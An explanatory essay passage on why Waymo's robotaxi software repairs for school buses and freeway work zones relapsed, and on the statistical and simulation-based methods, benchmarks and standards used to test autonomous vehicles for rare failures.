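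The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but not to a suspension, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). By then it was describing the fix more cautiously. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Waymo believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance, a weaker claim than saying they had resolved the issue.

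Waymo told a local television station that it had also worked with the Austin district on a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", as quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. A car that wrongly judges itself to be in the way has a problem with prediction and priorities. If Waymo needed more recordings of flashing lights, its cars may also have had trouble telling whether a bus was loading.

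### The dispute over whether the fix worked

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March" (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

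Both statements can be true. Whether a majority of incidents after the fix means that the fix failed depends on how long NHTSA kept counting, and NHTSA has not published the dates. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If the count ran until autumn 2026, it covered roughly 35 school weeks after the fix. An unchanged weekly rate would then put about 80 percent of the incidents after the fix (35/44), so a bare majority would mean that the rate had fallen considerably. If the count stopped in mid-January, only about six school weeks after the fix, a majority would mean that the rate had risen.

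Waymo's statement also suggests a large improvement, provided that the Austin district's cameras and ticketing continued as before. The district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November 2026 would have produced about 30 violations in Austin alone, rather than none. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, so cars may have passed buses elsewhere without anyone noticing.

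The November fix was probably incomplete, and something Waymo did later probably worked much better. Waymo hasn't said what that was. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026), the company supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time.

### Freeway work zones

It is less clear when the work-zone fault began. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo dates the affected systems back to March 2022, so it did not blame the fault on a recent release.

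| Date in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes or work zones | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| May 18 | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, then issued a recall and new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Sent out another update on November 6 |
| November 9 | 3, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued a second recall |

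In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area in May, they drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo said the May entries happened because the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

Waymo installed the remedy between June 16 and June 29. The new software was supposed to recognize work zones more reliably, give them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The company began returning to freeways on June 25.

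The recall documents list eight more incidents from October 1 onward. On November 6, Waymo sent out an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The next day, Rivers reports, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

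On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department noted these had happened despite the corrective actions taken after May 18. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country. On November 19 it filed the hand-signal recall and the second freeway recall, whose interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. None of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

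There were thirteen entries in 38 days in the spring and eleven in 40 days in the autumn, which looks like no progress. The comparison is rough, because Waymo had more cars by the autumn and hasn't published how many miles they drove on freeways. Also, twelve of the thirteen spring entries happened on two days. Every car runs much the same software, so if one car misjudges a closure, the next will probably misjudge it too. There were therefore fewer badly handled closures than entries, but a single misjudged closure can send a whole line of cars towards the workers.

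### A change in one part alters the rest

In engineering, a regression is a new failure in something that used to work. In the school bus case, Waymo said the new predictions caused malfunctions in existing features that relied on them to determine when the car was in the way.

Improving one part of a driving system can bring back a repaired failure. Suppose a car moves aside whenever it puts the chance that it is blocking a bus above 50 percent. For a school bus that is loading, the old prediction network put that chance at 30 percent, and the new one puts it at 60. The new network may still be more accurate overall, perhaps because it is much better at recognizing when a city bus is about to pull out. Engineers who test the network by itself will see better scores, even though the car now drives past loading school buses.

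Checking the complete car after every change is difficult because the number of possible interactions grows quickly. Twenty behaviours that can conflict make 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), and many of those conflicts arise only in particular kinds of scene. A repair is also a change, so it can create new conflicts. When Waymo raised the priority of work zones in June, for example, it also changed what its cars would do if they met both a line of cones and a stalled lorry.

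Releasing software to a few cars first can limit the damage from a regression, but not when the failure is rare. If 5 percent of Waymo's fleet had received a new version in autumn 2025, those cars would have driven about 100,000 miles a week. A fault that occurs once in 500,000 miles would have taken about five weeks to appear in those cars, but would have appeared four times a week in the full fleet. The August release fits this pattern, since the first event Waymo later linked to the fault came on September 22, about a week after the release became widespread.

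In January 2026, Koopman offered a broader explanation. The school bus problem had appeared suddenly, and he speculated that Waymo had made a major change to end-to-end machine learning. He had long predicted that such systems would do better in ordinary driving but prove "unruly" when engineers tried to fix edge cases. The timing fits his conjecture, and a network trained as a whole may have no separate part that engineers can correct without affecting others.

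Waymo's account doesn't need that explanation, because a new prediction method can disrupt an unchanged priority even in a fully modular system. Cruise also traced its 2023 bus crash to a software release. Waymo's engineers identified a specific conflict between two behaviours and started installing a correction within six days of deciding to do so. That would be surprising if nobody could tell the parts of the system apart, although much of the prediction may still have been learned end to end.

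### What retraining can miss

A network retrained on new examples may learn only what those examples have in common. The Phoenix closures had signs at the ramps. A network retrained on those closures could learn to obey ramp signs without learning anything about a line of cones beside the lane, which the cars encountered in the Bay Area a month later. Waymo hasn't published its training data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened.

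Engineers can test whether a repair works at new sites by keeping all recordings of some road closures out of the training data. For example, they could train the system on work zones in several cities and test it on one in another city. If the car improves only at the sites used in training, the retraining has not taught it to handle work zones in general.

Retraining can also make a network worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve many situations. Let L_new be the loss on the new examples and L_old the loss on the earlier ones. A training step that uses only the new examples changes the weights by −η∇L_new, where η is the size of the step and the gradient ∇L_new gives the effect of each weight on the loss. The earlier loss then changes by approximately

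ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new).

If both sets of examples move the weights in broadly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive and the earlier loss falls as well. If they move the weights in opposite directions, the product is negative and the car gets worse at handling the earlier situations. Cones could easily produce such a conflict, because they sometimes close a lane and sometimes mark the edge of an open one. A network retrained only on closed lanes may start to avoid every lane with cones beside it, including those that workers have left open.

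Engineers usually protect against this with replay, which mixes earlier examples into the new training. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to train a planner that scores a fixed library of possible paths. The planner drives in simulation until something goes wrong. The method then tests other paths from the library at moments linked to the mistake. If one of them would have worked, it becomes the correct answer for that moment. If none would have, the method discards the moment. The planner trains on these corrections together with those from previous rounds.

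Within a few rounds, a planner of moderate ability matched the best published systems on nuPlan, a simulated driving benchmark, and improved most clearly on difficult scenes. So learned planners can improve by correcting their own mistakes, at least in simulation. But replay protects only the abilities covered by the stored examples, and others can still fade. Gong and colleagues also point out that a corrected planner drives differently, so it meets new situations where it can make new mistakes. For instance, a car that learns to stay out of a closed lane has to merge into the next one more often.

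There is no public evidence that forgetting caused either of Waymo's relapses. The risk of forgetting is still a reason to retest old repairs after every retraining, even when the retraining is for an unrelated purpose.

### Several causes behind one failure

A repair can work perfectly and still look to the public like a failure. Suppose that 60 percent of school bus violations happen because the car judges itself to be in the way, 30 percent because it misreads the lights and 10 percent for other reasons. If engineers completely removed the first cause, 40 percent of the violations would remain, so the school district would still see cars passing its buses even though the repaired fault was gone.

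Something like this probably happened in Austin. Waymo's explanation was that the cars yielded and then changed course to let the bus through. Koopman objects that this doesn't match the videos, because in many of them the car never visibly stopped or even slowed down. The car that received a remote agent's wrong answer on January 12, 2026, had stopped first, NTSB investigators found, but new priorities inside the car could not have prevented the wrong answer. The November release also contained unspecified "enhancements" for school buses, so Waymo seems to have seen more than one thing to improve.

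From the beginning, Waymo attributed its work-zone failures to both how the software recognized work zones and how it ranked them among other hazards. Its June software addressed both causes, but recognition is harder to fix. Engineers can change the ranking in a single update, whereas recognition has to work for every arrangement of cones, barrels, signs and parked lorries that a road crew may set up. Wilkins quotes a description of the autumn failures as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that recognition was still a problem.

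Sometimes a repaired failure comes back because a later release undid the repair. In other cases it never went away, because the company had removed only its most common cause. Counting incidents can't distinguish between the two, but replaying the new incidents on the version that first contained the repair might. If that version handles them correctly, a later release has broken something.

### Retraining, reprioritising or staying away

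A new priority is the quickest of the three remedies and the easiest to check, since engineers can state it in a sentence and test whether the car obeys it. But it works only if the car recognizes the situation. Ranking school buses first doesn't help if the car mistakes the flashing lights for ordinary indicators. A fixed ranking will also be wrong in some situations. A car should stay stopped behind a loading school bus, but if it does the same everywhere else, it may block an ambulance.

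Retraining is slower than the other two fixes, and its side effects are harder to foresee. But it is the only one of the three that can teach a network to recognize what it has been missing, and it may also help with scenes absent from the training data. When the fault is in recognition, retraining is often the only practical way to let the car drive again where the fault occurred.

Koopman argues that Waymo should have narrowed its operating domain early on to exclude loading school buses, because a robotaxi should handle any specific situation at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver would. If it can't, the situation belongs outside its domain until it can. Narrowing the domain works even before anyone has found the cause of a failure. Waymo did this for freeways in the spring, according to NHTSA's letter on the recall, and tightened its weather limits after the flood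 incident.

How well avoiding a situation works depends on whether the company can define where and when it occurs. Waymo can remove freeways from its cars' routes, but school buses are harder to avoid because they move. The Austin district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to School Transportation News, a total of more than eight hours every school day. Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as avoiding scheduled stops around the published times, and notes that the district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo could also have its cars treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. That would cause some needless waiting, but the cars would no longer have to interpret the bus's lights.

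Waymo responded to the school district's request to suspend service by citing its low overall rate of injuries to pedestrians. That rate is relevant to whether its cars should be on the road at all, but not to whether they should drive near loading school buses before a repair has been shown to work. The case for a temporary restriction is much stronger after one repair has failed, because the company's tests have already given it false confidence about that fault. A restriction limited to known stops and times would have been a much smaller burden on Waymo than the district's full request.

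Keeping cars off freeways stops them from entering closed freeway lanes, but it also removes the evidence of whether a repair works. Waymo lifted its earlier restriction in June because it had new software, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. KQED reports that California's order covers testing as well as ordinary operation and will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo will therefore have to gather much of its evidence from simulation, private tracks and roads in other states.

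### Repairs that last

The best argument for software repair is that it can correct many cars quickly. In November 2025, Waymo changed the behaviour of more than 3,000 cars in 12 days. Nothing comparable exists for human drivers, because a fine corrects at most the driver who receives it. Koopman quotes an Austin school police official who said that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles for passing its buses.

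The same official said that about 98 percent of drivers cited in the first semester were not cited again. Koopman concludes that people are more trainable than Waymo's cars. The figure exaggerates the effect of a fine, because most drivers meet few loading school buses in one semester and would probably have avoided a second ticket anyway. His criticism still has some force, because a person who has understood the rule for one stopped bus will usually apply it to the next, whatever the lights look like, while Waymo needed several attempts.

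Some repairs seem to have lasted. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records Waymo's May 2025 recall of 1,212 driving systems that had run software older than a release of November 7, 2024. Cars with the older software had sometimes hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's later recalls concern other faults, involving school buses, floods, work zones and hand signals, which suggests that the repair lasted but doesn't prove that no car has hit a gate since. There was less time to test Cruise's correction after its bus crash, because the company stopped its driverless service seven months later. If Waymo's statement about citations is complete, its eventual repair for school buses may also last.

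The public record probably makes repairs look less reliable than they are, because a repaired fault leads to further news reports, and sometimes a second recall, only if it returns. Companies also correct many faults without a recall, and outsiders don't know how many of those corrections last. NHTSA could make the record much more useful by publishing the number of incidents and the miles driven before and after the remedy for each software recall.

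## Why testing misses rare failures

Waymo's repairs for school buses and work zones presumably passed the company's tests before they proved inadequate on the road. A test can miss a rare failure because the failure doesn't happen during testing. It can also miss one that does happen. For example, a test that counts only collisions would miss a car driving past a loading school bus without hitting anything.

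### How many miles without a death

The most direct test of a driverless car is to drive it and count what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

Suppose the fleet's true rate is F deaths per mile and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n. Even a dangerous fleet might manage this by luck, so Kalra and Paddock looked for the distance at which a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

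(1 − F)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. A test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the current rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the distance to about 272 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo, they were driving more than 4 million miles a week in the spring, so they probably reached 272 million within days.

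That doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars match human drivers on deaths. The calculation assumes no deaths, and the distance needed rises to 431 million miles with one death and 572 million with two. Waymo's safety page doesn't count fatal crashes separately. It groups them with crashes that cause serious injury, and its figures imply about three crashes in the combined group. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to reach a statistical conclusion about fatalities.

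The national rate is also a crude benchmark. It covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, and NHTSA's estimates for individual states range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The required test distance therefore ranges from 188 million to 637 million miles, depending on which state's drivers a fleet has to match.

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22 percent chance of driving 272 million miles without a death (e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22). If the test requires no deaths over that distance, most such fleets would fail to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

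Measuring the death rate takes much longer. After x deaths, the uncertainty in the rate is about 1.96/√x of its value, at 95 percent confidence. Reducing that to 20 percent takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show that it is 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of succeeding if it really is. That would take over 50 years at 4 million miles a week, or about 11 years if Waymo's mileage grows to a billion a year.

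Road testing is much better for measuring common harms than rare ones. To show that it matches the human rate, a fleet needs 3.9 million miles without a reported injury for injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash for crashes. But if the remaining risk comes from a heavy tail of rare hazards, a fleet can measure its overall crash rate well without encountering most of the hazards that contribute to it.

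### Do miles driven by old software count?

Driving 272 million miles takes 68 weeks at 4 million miles a week. Waymo changes its software far more often than that, so no single version drives nearly that many miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them would weaken the statistics. It notes that researchers also pool data from several manufacturers when they study emergency braking. Pooling is a fair way to judge the fleet's record so far, but a weaker basis for predicting how the next release will perform. Waymo treats that as a separate question and tests each release to answer it.

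According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a claim about reliability only if the software is the same version. Statistical models can sometimes carry evidence from one version to the next, but this is probably infeasible for machine-learning components because nobody can explain them well enough. Waymo's August 2025 release supports not counting miles driven on earlier versions. Its cars had driven tens of millions of miles before then without any known trouble at school buses, and those miles gave no warning of what the new prediction method would do.

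However, ignoring every earlier mile seems wasteful when most of the car's behaviour probably hasn't changed. One compromise is conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers specify what they already believe about the car and assume the worst about everything else.

Let b be the death rate that the car has to beat. Suppose the engineers are confident, with probability θ, that the true rate is no higher than some much lower figure, g. The worst case consistent with this belief is that the rate is exactly g with probability θ and otherwise only just above b, where a clean record does least to expose the problem. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the target are at least

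θ/(1 − θ) × e^((b − g)n).

For 95 percent confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1. If b is the current human rate, g is a tenth of it and θ is 90 percent, this takes about 75 million miles, compared with 272 million in the simple calculation. If θ is only 50 percent, it takes 297 million, more than the simple calculation requires. The required mileage depends mostly on the engineers' prior confidence, so the dispute shifts to the basis for that confidence.

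Developers might use miles driven by the previous version as evidence that a new version is safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research that carries safe miles over on the assumption that a change has improved the car. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to new conditions, such as a new season in the same city, when weather and traffic records suggest that they are less hazardous. But a change to the car can also make it worse, in which case the assumption of improvement is false.

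Testing has two further limits, even for a car that never changes. First, some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which developed the conservative method for driverless cars. Second, miles may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts independence, a long enough run without failures eventually reduces confidence instead of building it. A very long clean record can mean that the car has been driving repeatedly in the same easy conditions.

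*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, defends the simple mileage calculation as a check on ambitious claims. The calculation assumes that nothing changes and that every mile is relevant, so a company whose claim fails even under those favorable conditions has claimed too much. Passing the check proves much less, because those conditions may not hold in practice.

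A company can limit the harm while it gathers evidence by deploying in stages and driving more only as its safe miles accumulate, so that few people are exposed while confidence is low. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* also describes this approach, known as "confidence bootstrapping". Every major update should in principle restart some of this process, but a company that updates its whole fleet within weeks has little time to do so.

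### Estimating what nobody has seen

Counting only deaths leaves most of a fleet's data unused, because deaths are so rare. Cars encounter unexpected situations much more often, and engineers can use these to estimate how many hazards the fleet has yet to meet. Good's rule gives the chance that the next unexpected situation will be of a new kind, and it also gives the rate per mile at which new kinds appear.

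Suppose surprises of kind i happen λ_i times per mile on average. Over n miles, the chance of never meeting that kind is e^(−λ_i n), and the chance of meeting it exactly once is λ_i n e^(−λ_i n). Adding up over all kinds, the expected number seen exactly once is

N₁ = Σ λ_i n e^(−λ_i n).

The rate at which kinds that the fleet has never met will start to turn up is

Σ λ_i e^(−λ_i n) = N₁/n.

If a fleet has driven a million miles and met 50 kinds of surprise exactly once each, it can be expected to meet a new kind about every 20,000 miles (1,000,000/50). This estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common they are. A count of 50 typically varies by about 7 through chance, so the true figure could easily be from 17,000 to 23,000 miles.

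The rate falls as the fleet drives on and the more common kinds stop being new. Good and George Toulmin extended the rule in 1956 to predict this. If N₂ kinds have turned up twice and N₃ three times, driving a further fraction t of the original distance should add about

N₁t − N₂t² + N₃t³ − …

new kinds. With 50 kinds seen once, 20 seen twice and 10 seen three times, another half-million miles should bring about 21 (25 − 5 + 1.25). The prediction becomes unreliable once the extra distance exceeds the original distance, so a million miles of testing can't forecast the next hundred million.

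The rule also doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be. If one in 500 leads to a crash, the fleet in the example can expect such a crash about every 10 million miles, but engineers would have to estimate the one-in-500 figure some other way. The rule also counts only surprises that somebody noticed. Reviewers can easily spot hard braking or a safety driver's takeover in the log, but if a car drives smoothly past a school bus it should have stopped for, the log may contain nothing unusual, and they won't add the error to the list.

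### Replay, closed-loop tests and scenario libraries

In simulation, engineers can repeat a dangerous scene as often as they like without putting anyone at risk. In replay, the cheapest form of simulation, they feed recorded sensor data to the new software and compare its decisions with what the old software or a human driver did. Because the data is real, replay is a good way to check whether an update has changed how the software interprets a scene that once caused trouble.

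However, a recording can't respond to the car. If the new software brakes a second earlier than the old one did, the next images still show the road from a car that hasn't braked, and the driver behind doesn't react. Errors that compound as a car drifts off its line therefore can't develop in replay. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) calls closed-loop testing the most credible way to assess end-to-end driving because the software has to recover from its own actions.

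A closed-loop simulator has to generate whatever the recording lacks, including new camera images and other drivers' reactions. A good network may fail the test if the images look slightly wrong, and one that drives too aggressively may pass if the simulated drivers give way more readily than real ones.

Engineers usually keep a library of scenes, some of them from crashes, and run each new release through it. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in their place. The software avoided all of the crashes in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent in the role of the other driver.

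This is good evidence that Waymo's software doesn't make the mistakes that killed people in Chandler. It is weak evidence about mistakes peculiar to the software, because a library of human crashes contains only situations in which people failed. For example, three human drivers in a row would rarely steer between the cones of a closed lane. A library of the fleet's past failures fills part of that gap and is essential for catching a repaired failure that comes back, but it can't include a failure that hasn't happened yet.

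### Making rare events common

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named the underlying problem in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Safety-critical events are so rare, among so many possible combinations of traffic, that nearly all driving data contain no information about them. This makes testing slow and training noisy. The problem gets worse as the car gets safer. If a car crashes on one simulated trip in a million, measuring its crash rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 million trips. Halving the crash rate doubles that to 192 million.

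Testers can escape some of this by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose p(x) is the probability of a trip x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator. The crash rate in real traffic is then approximately

(1/n) Σ c_i × p(x_i)/q(x_i),

where c_i is 1 if trip i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in a million in real traffic but on one in 100 in the simulator, each crash that results counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It can give the right answer from far fewer trips.

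Choosing what to alter in the simulation is hard because a single trip involves thousands of small decisions by the surrounding drivers, and nearly all of them are irrelevant to whether the car crashes. If the simulator makes every driver reckless, the traffic becomes unrealistic, and the corrections for this change vary so much between trips that a few trips dominate the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to choose when to act dangerously. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this because uneventful moments vastly outnumber the few that matter. The team removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so nearly every example helped the simulated drivers learn how to cause a crash. The team then drove a real automated car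 on test tracks while its software responded to these simulated vehicles, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

On those figures, evidence that would take 272 million ordinary miles might take between 2,720 and 272,000. This saving applies only to dangers that the traffic model can produce. If the model contains no police officers, the simulator will never generate one, and no correction can account for the crashes missed as a result. The estimate is also only as accurate as p(x). If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be about half the true rate.

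Later research has used the same idea for training as well as measurement. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) points out that a fixed set of difficult scenes goes stale. As a driving policy learns to handle them, its remaining failures become rarer and move elsewhere. The proposed system, ADV-0, therefore trains an attacker and a driving policy against each other. The attacker controls the other traffic and aims for a set of movements Y with probability proportional to

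p(Y) × e^(−J/τ),

where p(Y) is how likely the movements are in normal traffic, J is how well the policy scores against them and τ controls how aggressive the attacker is. Suppose a normal manoeuvre has a 99 percent chance and leaves the policy with a score of 10, while a sharp cut-in has a 1 percent chance and leaves it with 0. With τ = 2, the attacker would choose the cut-in about 60 percent of the time. The factor p(Y) keeps it from choosing movements that real drivers would almost never make.

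Because J is the policy's full score, the attacker is also rewarded for making the car leave the road or stall. Earlier attackers usually targeted only collisions, so a policy trained against them could stay weak in other ways. The experiments indicate that ADV-0 exposes varied failures and helps policies handle dangers they haven't trained on. But the attacker acts only by changing how other road users move, so it isn't designed to find errors such as a car misreading a flooded road.

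### What a benchmark score leaves out

Researchers often compare driving networks by their scores on a standard set of simulated routes. One widely used set is Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score, out of 100, combines how much of the route a network completes with penalties for offences such as collisions and running red lights.

In June 2026, Sahu and colleagues published 100 additional routes for the same simulator and scoring program. The routes cover work zones, pedestrians who step out away from a crossing, and people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. The researchers tested two published networks on them without retraining. LEAD, which uses cameras, lidar and radar, scored 94.70 on Bench2Drive but 39.95 on the new routes. SimLingo, which uses only cameras, fell from 85.07 to 41.00.

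| Scene | Routes | LEAD's driving score | LEAD's routes with a collision | SimLingo's driving score | SimLingo's routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 39.11 | 36% | 33.29 | 45% |
| Pedestrians stepping out | 10 | 40.64 | 70% | 55.76 | 50% |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 43.66 | 60% | 69.71 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 39.95 | 43% | 41.00 | 45% |

In one scene, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD had the child in view for 1.2 seconds before the collision, alternated between braking and accelerating, and hit the child at 21 km/h. SimLingo had the child in view for 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 36 km/h. At that speed, even instant hard braking would probably not have stopped the car in time, so SimLingo's main error was driving too fast for the visibility.

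The new routes use towns that CARLA has long offered and that were part of the networks' training, and their hazards are ones that any city driver meets. LEAD's score of 94.70 therefore gave almost no indication of how it would handle a different selection of ordinary hazards. Its advantage of nearly 10 points over SimLingo also disappeared on the new routes, where LEAD completed 37 successfully and SimLingo completed 48, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

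There is also some reason to doubt the scoring. SimLingo is listed as succeeding on 80 percent of the 15 routes with hidden road users and colliding on 40 percent. Unless the table contains a mistake, at least three routes count as successes despite a collision. Sahu and colleagues also propose a stricter "SafeDriving Score", on which LEAD gets 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27. Most of the drop from the original scores comes from multiplying by a comfort score that penalises jerky driving. The added safety penalties alone lowered LEAD's score only from 39.95 to 36.88.

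These results don't measure how safe a commercial robotaxi is. LEAD and SimLingo are research networks driving in a computer-graphics simulation, without the remote assistance or separate checking layer that Waymo's cars have. No one can convert a score of 40 into crashes per mile, because the researchers chose the scenes for their difficulty and not in proportion to how often they occur. LEAD's 70 percent collision rate for pedestrians stepping out comes from seven collisions on only ten routes, so the rate on a larger set of similar scenes could plausibly be below 40 percent or above 90 percent.

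The results suggest that passing any test set, including a company's private one, is evidence about scenes like those in the set. Engineers can easily overestimate how many other scenes are similar enough for the result to apply. Waymo's work-zone failures show that commercial cars can have trouble with the same kind of scene, but not that the causes are the same or that the trouble is nearly as common. Sahu and colleagues plan to add school buses with extended stop arms next.

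### Tests built from a network's own weaknesses

Engineers can have a program search for failures instead of adding scenes by hand. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of this approach. Early tools looked for scenes that broke a formally written safety rule, later ones used reinforcement learning to find likely failures, and recent ones use language models to write scenes from a description. Each stage broadened the search, but it still depended on a rule, score or prompt that someone had chosen. Two scenes that both end in a crash may also have different causes, as when the driving system notices a car too late in one and steers indecisively in the other.

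SPHINX looks for the cause before it writes the next test. It runs a driving network in a simulator and gives each frame a score,

ρ = λ_g Γ + λ_u U + λ_Δ Δ,

where the λ values are weights. Γ is the share of the network's visual attention that falls on things irrelevant to driving, such as buildings or sky. U is how uncertain the network is about its steering, throttle and braking, which SPHINX estimates from how much its output varies over repeated runs. Δ is how abruptly the controls change between frames. A vision-language model then examines the stretches around high-scoring frames and describes what seems to be going wrong. A language model turns that diagnosis into new scenes, the simulator checks that they are physically possible, and the network trains on them.

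In one example, a vehicle approached on the wrong side of the road. The original network kept the throttle open, barely steered, and braked fully only at the last moment. SPHINX identified the problem as hesitation and generated scenes that required early braking. After retraining, the network released the throttle and braked steadily while the other vehicle was still some distance away.

TransFuser, a network that combines cameras and lidar, succeeded in 31 percent of the test scenes before retraining and 88 percent afterwards. Retraining on scenes from two competing methods raised its success rate to 50 and 65 percent. Three other networks improved by similar amounts.

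These figures probably overstate how well SPHINX works. Do and colleagues built the test set by pooling scenes generated by the three methods, so each network was tested partly on scenes from the same source as its training scenes. They don't report a test on independently written scenes or on recordings of real traffic. All the results also come from five types of scene that engineers already know to test, such as a sudden cut-in or a parked vehicle pulling out.

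The score ρ can miss errors that a network makes steadily, and this limitation matters more for rare failures. The score is high when a network wavers, switches between plans or attends to the wrong part of the image. It is low when a network attends to the right object but steadily does the wrong thing, so the vision-language model may never examine that part of the drive. For example, the score could miss an error like PlanT 2.0's ordinary-looking plan to drive on towards a car that was pulling out.

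The checks on new scenes can also remove realistic dangers. SPHINX is supposed to reject scenes in which other road users break traffic rules, so that any crash reflects a fault in the network and not an impossible situation. The check can't be completely strict, because one of SPHINX's five test types is a wrong-way driver. A strict check would exclude many situations that a car has to survive on real roads, where some people drive the wrong way and others cross in the middle of the block, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe.

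### Standards for hazards nobody knows about

The industry standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses failures that no list of tests contains. It covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a network misreading a hand signal, while ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them.

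For known hazards, engineers change the design or narrow the operating domain, and then test the result. They can't do this for unknown hazards, so under the standard they search for them through long drives, randomised simulation and analysis of what might trigger a mistake. They can then treat each hazard they find as a known one. The company also has to decide in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable, show evidence that it has reached that level, and keep monitoring its cars after release.

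This is a sensible way to organize the work, but it doesn't remove the statistical problem. If a company sets a limit of one serious event per 100 million miles, it needs to drive about 300 million miles without a serious event to prove that it meets the limit. Good's rule can help decide when to stop exploring, because it estimates how quickly unknown kinds are still turning up, but it can't show that none of the remaining kinds is catastrophic.

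UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 whose drafting Koopman led, covers the argument built on that evidence. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists subjects the argument has to address but sets no minimum mileage or test score. It also calls for independent assessment and requires the company to track measurements that would show if an assumption had stopped being true.

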